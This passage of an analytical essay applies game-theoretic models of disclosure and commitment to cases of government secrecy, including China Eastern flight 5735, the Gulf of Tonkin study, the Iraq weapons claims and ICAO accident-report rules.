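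Outside evidence pushes a government to publish only in some cases. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that its effect depends on whether hiding or publishing harms the government. Their argument starts from the result that when two people disagree, each expects new evidence, on average, to move the other's opinion closer to their own. A government that has withheld a finding disagrees with the public, so it expects outside evidence to move public opinion towards the finding.

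If hiding its findings can hurt a government, for example because exposure may bring a penalty, the government hides them only when silence leaves the public with a better opinion than the truth would. It expects outside evidence to lower that opinion, so such evidence gives it less reason to stay silent and it publishes more. Kartik and colleagues illustrate such a penalty with the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims.

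If publishing would do some harm, perhaps by revealing a source, a government undecided about whether to publish has a more favorable finding than the public assumes. It expects outside evidence to improve the public's opinion without that harm, so it publishes less.

To show how large these effects can be, the table adds an outside inquiry to the earlier examples with findings between 0 and 1. The inquiry has an even chance of establishing the truth. The first two rows assume that half of governments have no finding to publish, while the last assumes that everyone knows a finding exists.

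| Cost to the government | Findings hidden without the outside inquiry | Findings hidden with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.41 | Below 0.41 |
| 0.05 for hiding | Below 0.37 | Below 0.32 |
| 0.15 for publishing | Below 0.30 | Below 0.60 |

The outside inquiry leaves the public worse informed in the last case. Governments now publish only 40 per cent of findings, and the inquiry establishes half of the rest, so the public learns 70 per cent in total, the same as before. But the findings that stay secret could now be anywhere below 0.60, whereas before the public knew they were below 0.30.

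These results assume that each party has separate evidence. Kartik and colleagues also consider two parties that may hold the same evidence and face no penalty for hiding or publishing it. If both want the public to believe the same thing, they publish more than one would alone. If they want opposite things, each publishes less, because when neither publishes, the public can't tell which of them is hiding something. Two hostile states with copies of one recording might therefore both withhold parts of it.

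### China Eastern flight 5735

On 21 March 2022, China Eastern flight 5735 was cruising at 29,100 feet from Kunming to Guangzhou when it dived to about 7,400 feet. It climbed briefly to 8,600 feet and then fell again, according to the tracking data in Flightradar24's *China Eastern Airlines flight 5735 crashes en route to Guangzhou*. It hit a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 123 passengers and nine crew.

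The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) led the inquiry, and the NTSB took part because the plane was American-made. Engineers from both agencies worked on the badly damaged recorders in Beijing and Washington, and recovered flight data and clear sound from all four channels of the cockpit voice recorder. The NTSB gave the sound files to the CAAC without keeping a copy, but kept its working files of the flight data in case the CAAC needed help with the final report (Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*).

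The first exposure came in May 2022, within two months of the crash, when The Wall Street Journal reported American officials' preliminary view that someone in the cockpit had put the plane into its dive. The CAAC had already denied speculation about pilot suicide, according to Regan in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*. It also complained that speculation had "gravely misled the public". China Eastern reportedly tightened its cockpit safety rules after the crash (Fortune, 2022). This might mean that the airline suspected a pilot, but it would also be a sensible precaution if the airline didn't know the cause.

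The CAAC's later statements were a few paragraphs long, and none gave a cause. They reported no fault in the plane before take-off, no dangerous weather, and a crew that was licensed, rested and healthy.

American law at first protected this silence. The NTSB may not release records from a foreign inquiry until the investigating country publishes its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first (ICAO, *United States SIP practices*). On 20 March 2024, NTSB investigator Sathya Silva warned Lin Hang, the head of the CAAC's accident division, that the two-year period ended the next day and that she expected media requests. She added that the NTSB would prefer the CAAC to release any data itself, in its final report. Lin asked for a video meeting, but the rest of his answer is blacked out in the copy published as *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*.

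Silva's preference makes sense for an agency that depends on foreign cooperation. If investigators abroad expect Washington to publish what they send, they may send less. The NTSB could at least point out that the law left it no choice.

The CAAC now knew that *e* had risen sharply for the flight data, yet it became more secretive. Its March 2024 statement, published within about a day of Silva's warning, was its last. Tuoi Tre News' *Four years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers* (2026) notes that it issued no statement on the next two anniversaries. In May 2025 it refused a citizen's request for its progress report, saying that release "may endanger national security and social stability". The refusal letter cites two articles of China's disclosure regulations but doesn't explain the danger. Copies circulated on social media, and Deutsche Welle said a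 year later that it had not been able to verify the document.

In January 2026 a Chinese citizen asked the NTSB for its records under the US Freedom of Information Act. Fliegerfaust reports that the agency found 2,818 pages and released 1,959 of them, along with the flight data, on 29 April. The main document was a 33-page report on the flight recorders, dated 1 July 2022. The requester posted the files online, and Chinese platforms began deleting posts about them within about a day. On 1 May the NTSB put the recorder report on its own website, confirming that it was genuine.

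The data show that both fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" while the plane was cruising, and that the engines then slowed. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so an accidental knock is unlikely to have moved them. Nobody moved them back before the recording ended. Graphs in the report show the control columns moving forward and the control wheels turning back and forth while the plane rolled. The NTSB doesn't discuss those movements in the text or give a probable cause.

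The recording stopped at about 26,000 feet, when the engines no longer supplied power, so it can't explain the brief climb near the end of the flight. It also doesn't show who moved the switches or why. Jeff Guzzetti, a former American accident investigator, thinks the wheel movements suggest two people were struggling for control. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told The New York Times that the evidence for a struggle wasn't "totally conclusive". There were three pilots on the flight deck, and the 2022 leak left open the possibility that someone else had broken in. Both experts still think a person in the cockpit deliberately cut off the fuel, and a mechanical failure would be very hard to reconcile with the data.

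The voice recorder had a battery and kept running, so its recording might settle who acted. As far as anyone outside China knows, the CAAC has the only copies. Investigators rarely publish cockpit audio, out of consideration for the dead and their families, but final reports normally quote the parts that matter.

Disagreement about who acted might have delayed a final report, but the CAAC still issued short statements in 2023 and 2024. It may have stopped because Washington could now release the data at any time. After a release, another notice that mentioned only a sound plane and a healthy crew would have looked worse than no notice. The exposure condition predicts this shift from denial to silence as *e* rises. Alternatively, the CAAC may have had nothing it was willing to add.

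Censoring the posts fits a wish to keep the finding from people in China, where exposure was much less complete than abroad. The value of *e* can be close to 1 for foreign aviation experts and far lower for voters or citizens who see only what censors leave online. The model of Kartik and colleagues suggests another reading, in which Beijing mainly wanted to avoid officially announcing that a pilot had killed 131 other people, and so had less reason to publish once the Americans could do it instead. But a government that was content for the public to learn the truth from Washington would not have wanted platforms to delete the posts.

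The release damaged the CAAC's earlier denial more than its statements that the pilots were licensed, rested and healthy, which could be true even if one of them cut off the fuel. By early May, the CAAC had not answered questions from CNN or The New York Times about the data. Answering might have required it to withdraw the denial or repeat it despite hard evidence to the contrary.

### The Gulf of Tonkin study

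The Chinese inquiry concerned a recent disaster, but a finding can be embarrassing even when the event is decades old. On 4 August 1964, the crews of two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. One of the ships really had been attacked two days earlier. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress passed a resolution that he later used to authorize fighting in Vietnam.

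Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, re-examined the agency's original intercepts of foreign communications and concluded that no attack had taken place on 4 August. He also found that the agency had given policymakers the intercepts that seemed to show an attack and left out most of those that didn't. His study appeared in 2001 in a classified in-house journal.

The New York Times revealed the study's existence on 31 October 2005. According to its sources, Hanyok thought the first misreading of the intercepts was an honest mistake, which mid-level officers then covered up to protect themselves rather than to help Johnson. Hanyok and other government historians had argued since 2002 for publishing the study, but senior officials refused. An intelligence official told the newspaper that by 2003 those senior officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence used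 to justify the invasion of Iraq.

An NSA spokesman denied that politics was involved and said the agency had delayed the study to provide more context. A month later it released the study with more than 140 related documents. A collection that large takes time to prepare, which supports the spokesman's account, but it need not have taken from 2002 to 2005, and the agency may have moved faster because of the article. Protecting sources is a weak reason to withhold intercepts that were nearly 40 years old when the study appeared, and the NSA had already begun publishing decoded Soviet messages from the 1940s in 1995.

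If the intelligence official was right, withholding the study was a poor decision even for the agency's own purposes. Historians inside the government wanted the study published and others had read it, so exposure was fairly likely. When it came, the news story linked Tonkin to Iraq, the comparison officials had reportedly hoped to avoid.

Concealment worked much better for those who hid the evidence in 1964. In the first example, a loss of 9 that arrives 41 years later counts as only 0.12 when the decision is made, and by 2005 most of the people responsible had long since left. Senate hearings in 1968 and the leaked Pentagon Papers in 1971 did raise doubts about the attack much sooner. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 36 per cent in 1974. But that decade also included heavy casualties in Vietnam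 and the Watergate scandal, so surveys can't isolate the effect of Tonkin.

### Trust after the Iraq weapons claims

The Iraq case mainly involved claims that proved false, but American intelligence agencies also withheld doubts. In October 2002 they produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a public version. The classified version recorded specific objections from the State and Energy departments, including to the claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The public version left out or softened much of this uncertainty, and the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the omissions in 2004.

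Americans' trust in the Bush administration fell as searches of Iraq found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. In Gallup polls, the share who thought the administration had deliberately misled the public about the weapons rose from 31 per cent in mid-2003 to 50 per cent in April 2005. The question measures suspicion of one government over one issue, and the war was going badly by 2005, which may have contributed to the rise.

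The damage to credibility carried over to later governments. In August 2013 British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government had carried out a chemical attack near Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron, who had not been in government in 2003, told Parliament that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. The House of Commons rejected his motion for military action by 285 votes to 272. Some members accepted the accusation but opposed the motion because they doubted that air strikes would help, so the vote is weaker evidence of disbelief than Cameron's remark suggests.

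Skeptics of American intelligence still cited the Iraq weapons claims in 2022. That February, the United States warned that Russia might use a fake video to justify invading Ukraine. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked the State Department's spokesman for evidence, telling him, "I remember WMDs in Iraq", and recalling official assurances that Kabul would not fall. The Washington Post reported later that year that the Iraq claims had made some European officials wary of the American warnings about Ukraine.

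Other sceptics had reasons unrelated to Iraq. After the invasion, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would demand too much of Russia. They had seen the same troops but judged Moscow's intentions differently, which they could do without distrusting Washington. Ukrainian leaders also feared that talk of war would damage their economy. Iraq therefore explains part of the doubt in 2022. It explains more of the doubt among journalists who had asked for proof than among governments with their own intelligence.

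The invasion made the American warnings more credible than any further assurance could have. In Sobel's terms, the US government had told the truth about something important that everyone could check. This made its reports on Russia easier to believe, but an opportunistic government would also have told the truth, since it had nothing to gain by inventing an invasion.

### When exposure costs little

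French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in July 1985, killing a photographer. New Zealand police arrested two of the agents within days, so another government held much of the evidence from the start. An official French inquiry nevertheless cleared the secret service in August. After newspapers contradicted the inquiry, the defence minister resigned, and on 22 September the prime minister admitted that French agents had sunk the ship under orders.

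President François Mitterrand won re-election in 1988. Many French voters supported the nuclear tests that the Rainbow Warrior had been on its way to protest, and by then they had other issues to vote on. In 2005, nine years after Mitterrand died, Le Monde published an account by the former head of the secret service, who wrote that Mitterrand had personally approved the operation to sink the ship.

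The leak of Germany's assessment of the origin of COVID-19 also came too late to do much harm to Angela Merkel, the main decision-maker, who had left office more than three years earlier. The governments that followed could say they hadn't made the original decision to withhold it. A new government can even gain by exposing an old one's lie, as Yeltsin did over flight 007, if people blame the leaders who told it rather than the country.

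A government that few people believe also has little to lose from exposure. If being believed is worth only 0.2 a year, *C* falls from 9 to 1.8, and at a 10 per cent chance of exposure the government will hide any finding if doing so gains it more than 0.18. Each exposure confirms people's distrust, which keeps the expected loss from hiding small. This may help explain why Russia still denies shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, years after international investigators traced the missile to a Russian brigade. An admission would also bring claims for compensation, so a poor reputation is probably only part of the reason.

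Voters may forgive concealment if they approve of the secret or think it protected them. They may also have suspected the truth for so long that the official finding changes few minds. A government cannot rely much on either reaction, because it has to guess how people will see the secret when the finding comes out. Hanyok's study of Vietnam was mainly of historical interest in 2001, but after the invasion of Iraq two years later, it bore on whether Americans could trust the intelligence behind a war.

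## Rules that take the choice away

In most of the earlier models, a government sees its finding and then decides whether to publish it. A commitment removes that choice by setting a binding rule, before anyone knows the finding, about what will become public. Some of those governments would have welcomed such a rule. In the hostage example, a binding promise to publish any evidence would have led the government to choose the better policy.

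### A clearance that people believe

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) calculate how much a sender gains from commitment. Their example is a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the numbers also fit a government that people suspect of causing a disaster. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the government is innocent, and the public will accept a clearance if at least half of the governments that receive one are innocent.

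Suppose 30 out of 100 governments are innocent, and the public accepts a clearance only if at least half of the cleared governments are innocent. If ministers can write the report themselves, every report will clear the government, and the public will reject them all. If the inquiry always establishes the truth and publishes it, the government is cleared 30 per cent of the time. It can do better by committing to an inquiry that always clears the innocent and clears the guilty three times in seven. That inquiry clears all 30 innocent governments and 30 of the 70 guilty ones. Half of those cleared are innocent, so the public accepts the result, and the government is cleared 60 per cent of the time.

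Ministers might give the inquiry a narrow remit, covering only evidence that would expose four out of every seven guilty governments. The inquiry could then publish everything it found and would not have to lie.

The public gains nothing from this inquiry. People would assume guilt without it and be right about 70 governments in 100. They are right about the same number with it, because it exposes 40 guilty governments and clears the 30 innocent ones. A government can therefore use a commitment to make itself believable without revealing the full truth. How much it reveals depends on how demanding the public is.

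| Confidence the public demands | Governments cleared, out of 100 | Guilty ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

The government gains here because the public can only answer yes or no. In the five-grade example, the public's estimate averages 3 whatever the government commits to. A government that cares only about that average gains from commitment only if it avoids some burden, such as the effort of hiding a finding.

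Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a government can get the same outcome without promising to publish, provided the public knows exactly which investigation it ran and can check whatever it releases. If a finding is missing, people will then assume it was the worst possible one. Announcing the terms of reference and the planned tests can therefore bind a government quite tightly, as long as it can't run other tests in private.

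### The ruler who censors too much

*State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt 2015) studies a ruler who can pay to suppress bad news and citizens who may revolt. As in Dye's model, silence may mean there was nothing to report, and the ruler suppresses only news below a threshold. The paper proves that whenever censorship is costly, the ruler would do better on average by committing to censor slightly less than in equilibrium.

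Suppose reporters learn the government's grade, from 1 to 5, half the time, and suppressing a story leaves the ruler 0.4 of a grade worse off. In equilibrium, rulers suppress a 1 or a 2, and the public estimates the grade at 2.57 when it hears no news. A ruler with a 2 therefore gets 2.17 (2.57 minus 0.4) by suppressing the story, but only 2 by letting it run.

If rulers could bind themselves to let a 2 through, the 10 in every 100 who have a 2 would each lose 0.17. But the estimate after no news would rise to 2.67, so the 60 rulers about whom no news appears would each gain about 0.1. Their total gain would be more than three times the total loss. A ruler who already has a 2 ignores this benefit, because suppressing one story doesn't change what citizens expect rulers to do.

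A ruler might make the commitment by passing a law that punishes officials for censoring too much, or by giving the job to someone with less to lose if the regime falls. Shadmehr and Bernhardt think such devices allow only small changes, since an official with news that could start a revolution would suppress it anyway. They also find that when censorship is already hard, making it harder can help a ruler, because people then expect less of it. *A dynamic model of censorship* (2024) similarly concludes that being able to censor can shorten even a bad agent's time in the job, because an evaluator who may dismiss the agent distrusts the absence of bad news.

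### When hard evidence can replace a promise

Governments often can't make binding promises, so economists have asked when checkable evidence would work just as well. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study a sender who knows the truth and wants the same response whatever it is. They prove that this sender can do as well with evidence as with a binding promise only if at least one of the best plans it could commit to always produces the same response to the same finding and never leaves the sender worse off than publishing the truth would.

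The inquiry that clears three of every seven guilty governments fails the first condition, because it clears some guilty governments and not others. No government with proof of its own guilt would choose to be among the four that are not cleared.

Hard evidence works better when findings vary by degree. Suppose findings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the public supports a government if it expects the finding to be at least 0.6. If every government with a finding above 0.2 proves only that it is above 0.2, the public expects an average of 0.6, and 80 per cent of governments win support, compared with 40 per cent under full disclosure. A government with a finding of 0.9 is willing to make the same statement as one with a finding of 0.3, because it wins support either way. But full disclosure is also an equilibrium, since the public may take "above 0.2" to mean barely above 0.2.

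Ali and colleagues show that voluntary disclosure can come close to any result that a committed sender could achieve, under three assumptions. The sender never gains by revealing everything, every statement has a worst reading, and findings and the audience's payoffs vary continuously. The first assumption fits a state negotiating compensation, which would pay more if the other side knew exactly what it could afford, but not a government that can prove its innocence.

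In both papers the sender starts with its evidence. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, instead let the sender choose its investigations privately and publish whichever results it likes. In one equilibrium, the sender can still achieve the same result as if it had committed in advance, provided it can always run at least one investigation and the audience has a response harsh enough to deter other strategies.

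Suppose the government in the 30 per cent example has an equal chance of being able to commission one study or two, and publishes a favourable result if it gets one. Each study then needs to clear only 32 per cent of guilty governments, instead of 43, because the second attempts raise the overall share cleared to 43 per cent. The public still accepts the clearance.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, are less optimistic about a government that holds one public inquiry and may then run more in private. In their example, the public has three possible responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the government. If the public inquiry leaves opinion evenly divided, the government gets 2 and then has a strong incentive to investigate further and publish only a result that clears it. Because the public suspects this, the government cannot get the full value of commitment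 when the public is sufficiently unsure how many extra investigations it could run.

The problem doesn't arise in the yes-or-no example, where a cleared government has nothing more to gain. It also disappears if the public knows the maximum number of investigations, because the government can publish that many results to prove that none is missing. The two papers differ partly because Arieli and Stewart's main result allows the audience any belief after an unexpected disclosure, while Dai and colleagues restrict those beliefs.

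A compulsory register of investigations would help outsiders count them, but it wouldn't guarantee that governments reported the results. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 drug trials whose sponsors were legally required to report results to American regulators. Only 41 per cent met the one-year deadline.

### The rule on accident reports

Annex 13 is the broadest attempt to bind governments in this way. The duty to publish a final report began as a recommendation in 1979 and became a standard in 1994, according to *The Timely Release of Annex 13 Final Reports* (2024), a paper from the International Society of Air Safety Investigators. The 12-month deadline applies only "if possible", and ICAO can't fine a state that misses it.

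Compliance varies widely by region. IATA (2026) puts the overall rate for 2019 to 2023 at 63 per cent. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia, had the highest rate at 81 per cent, followed by North America at 78 and Europe at 75. Africa had the lowest at 19. Political openness doesn't explain this ranking, though each region had few accidents.

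Even an imperfect rule helps outsiders interpret silence. In the earlier example of 1,000 accidents, the chance that a missing report conceals an embarrassing finding would be 20 per cent at Africa's completion rate and 84 per cent at the former Soviet group's.

Some reports that seem to be missing do exist. An ICAO expert panel first found public reports for only 41 per cent of 1,157 fatal accidents between 1990 and 2016, as Plantin de Hugues (2025) recounts in *Research into the Number of Final Reports Publicly Available in APAC Region*. The panel then contacted governments and kept searching. By 2024 it had found reports for 74 per cent of fatal accidents between 1990 and 2021, according to ISASI. The increase is probably due partly to late publication and partly to better searching.

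States can also avoid the rule by treating a crash as a crime. ISASI says that some states misread a requirement to inform the security authorities and published no safety report when they suspected sabotage or another unlawful act. The standard still requires a report in such cases, though ISASI accepts that the public version may leave out material affecting national security. This misreading can't explain most of the missing reports. The Asia-Pacific region lacked about 60 reports on fatal civil accidents between 1990 and 2022, and at most 10 of those accidents involved unlawful acts.

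ICAO has tried to make it harder for states to stay silent. Since a 2019 amendment, if the investigating state publishes nothing within a reasonable time, another country that took part in the inquiry can start a process to release the inquiry's safety lessons. ICAO mentions four years in its guidance, and for flight 5735 that period ended in March 2026.

That same month, ICAO (2026) adopted new standards on conflicts of interest. They emphasise unrestricted access to evidence and clarify that a state can delegate an inquiry or invite independent observers, as Searle (2026) explains in *The Safety Paradox*. But ICAO says states "may" use delegation and observers, so a government with something to hide can decline both. The changes take effect in November 2028, according to MiGFlug's *ICAO Rewrites the Crash Investigation Rulebook*.

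Delegating an investigation can produce findings that a government would not have chosen to publish. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in 2014, Ukraine handed the safety investigation to the Netherlands. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in its October 2015 report that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace over the fighting. Ukraine probably expected the rest of the report to hurt Russia more, so delegating may have been an easy decision.

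### Boards and public inquiries

Annex 13 also requires each state to have an investigation authority that can resist political pressure. A law can give the authority its own powers and its members fixed terms, but politicians usually still appoint those members and set the budget. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a body whose report the leader can dictate with some probability.

Suppose an independent board would expose every guilty government in the 30 per cent example, but ministers can dictate its report half the time. Of 100 governments, the board then clears all 30 innocent ones and 35 of the 70 guilty ones. Only 46 per cent of the cleared governments are innocent, so the public rejects every clearance, including the true ones. If the board were free at least 57 per cent of the time, the public would accept them all. A small loss of independence can therefore make a board useless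 even to an innocent government.

Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 lets the chair of a public inquiry compel witnesses and documents, and requires the final report to be published. But a minister decides whether to hold the inquiry, sets its terms of reference and can end it early. The minister can also restrict public access to evidence and, if responsible for publishing the report, withhold parts of it in the public interest.

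In 2013 the home secretary, Theresa May, refused a coroner's request for an inquiry under the Act into the death of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer fatally poisoned in London. She acknowledged that international relations had been a factor. The High Court told her to reconsider, and the government announced an inquiry in July 2014, days after the destruction of flight 17. In 2016 the inquiry's chair, Robert Owen, publicly concluded that President Putin had probably approved the killing, although some of the evidence remained secret. Under the Act, the government could refuse an inquiry but had much less control over its conclusion once it began.

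### Laws on information and secrecy

Freedom of information laws require officials to release documents on request unless an exemption applies. They cover only what officials have written down, and the exemptions for security and diplomacy apply to many disputed events. American agencies can also refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. The CIA gave this answer in the 1970s about the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Such an answer preserves the doubt that Dye's model depends on. British ministers can veto a release, as Jack Straw did in 2009 with Cabinet minutes about the invasion of Iraq.

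Automatic declassification requires no request. Under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, most classified American records of historical value lose their classified status after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption. The period starts when officials create the document, not when the event happens. Hanyok's 2001 study of the Gulf of Tonkin could therefore have stayed secret until the end of 2026, 62 years after the incident.

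Such a distant deadline does little to deter concealment. In the earlier exposure model, the loss of 9 shrinks to 0.65 if exposure comes after 25 years, compared with 3.1 after ten.

Presidents can also postpone deadlines. A 1992 law required the release of all records on the assassination of President Kennedy by October 2017, unless the president certified that disclosure would do serious harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both delayed the release of some records, and Trump ordered the rest released in 2025.

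### Investigating together

A joint investigation gives several governments the same evidence, but its effect on disclosure depends on who can publish. Suppose three governments reach a finding together, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting to suppress it. The finding stays secret less than 1 per cent of the time if any of them can publish alone, but 49 per cent of the time if all three must agree.

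Five countries, including Ukraine and Malaysia, formed a joint team for the criminal investigation into flight 17. In 2019 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, publicly questioned the case against Russia. Dutch prosecutors could still take it to court because they were independent and didn't need every partner's political approval. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022.

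Governments can decline to join investigations that would require them to share information. Sweden refused to form a joint team with Denmark and Germany on Nord Stream in October 2022 because its prosecutor said the arrangement would require it to share information related to national security. Sweden later gave Germany evidence anyway, which suggests that it objected more to losing control over what it shared than to cooperating.

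### Investigating less and writing less

Critics of compulsory publication argue that governments will respond by learning less. Matthews and Postlewaite's model supports this argument, since its sellers test less when the law makes them disclose the results. In an earlier version of the work on covert learning, Escudé likewise finds that a sender influences its audience by remaining "selectively ignorant".

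How much a government chooses to learn depends on what it can prove. In the 30 per cent example, if a government can prove that it is at least 50 per cent likely to be innocent, it will design an inquiry that goes no further, and will be cleared 60 per cent of the time. If it can prove its innocence only when it is certain, it has to investigate fully, and will be cleared 30 per cent of the time. Escudé shows that the second arrangement is best for an audience that values information. But investigation is free in that model, and a real government might decide that a 30 per cent chance of being cleared isn't worth the expense.

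There is direct evidence that some officials avoid keeping records. In 2020 Ken Thomson, a senior Scottish civil servant, reminded colleagues in a WhatsApp group that their messages were "discoverable under FOI" and advised them to know where the "clear chat" button was. The exchange emerged in January 2024 at Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic.

It is much less clear how common this is. A House of Commons committee that reviewed Britain's freedom of information law in 2012 heard former ministers and officials complain that it discouraged frank advice, but couldn't conclude with any certainty that it had. Researchers have trouble measuring the effect because an unrecorded conversation leaves little evidence, and because officials also avoid writing things down for fear of leaks.

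Aviation reduces both risks by combining the duty to publish with a duty to investigate, and by restricting the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings. There is no sign in the available figures that the duty to publish has discouraged governments from investigating. Plantin de Hugues reports that final reports are public for 80 per cent of fatal accidents in the Asia-Pacific region between 2017 and 2022, compared with 70 per cent for the period since 1990, even though investigators have had less time to finish the recent ones. These figures don't show whether the reports have become less thorough.
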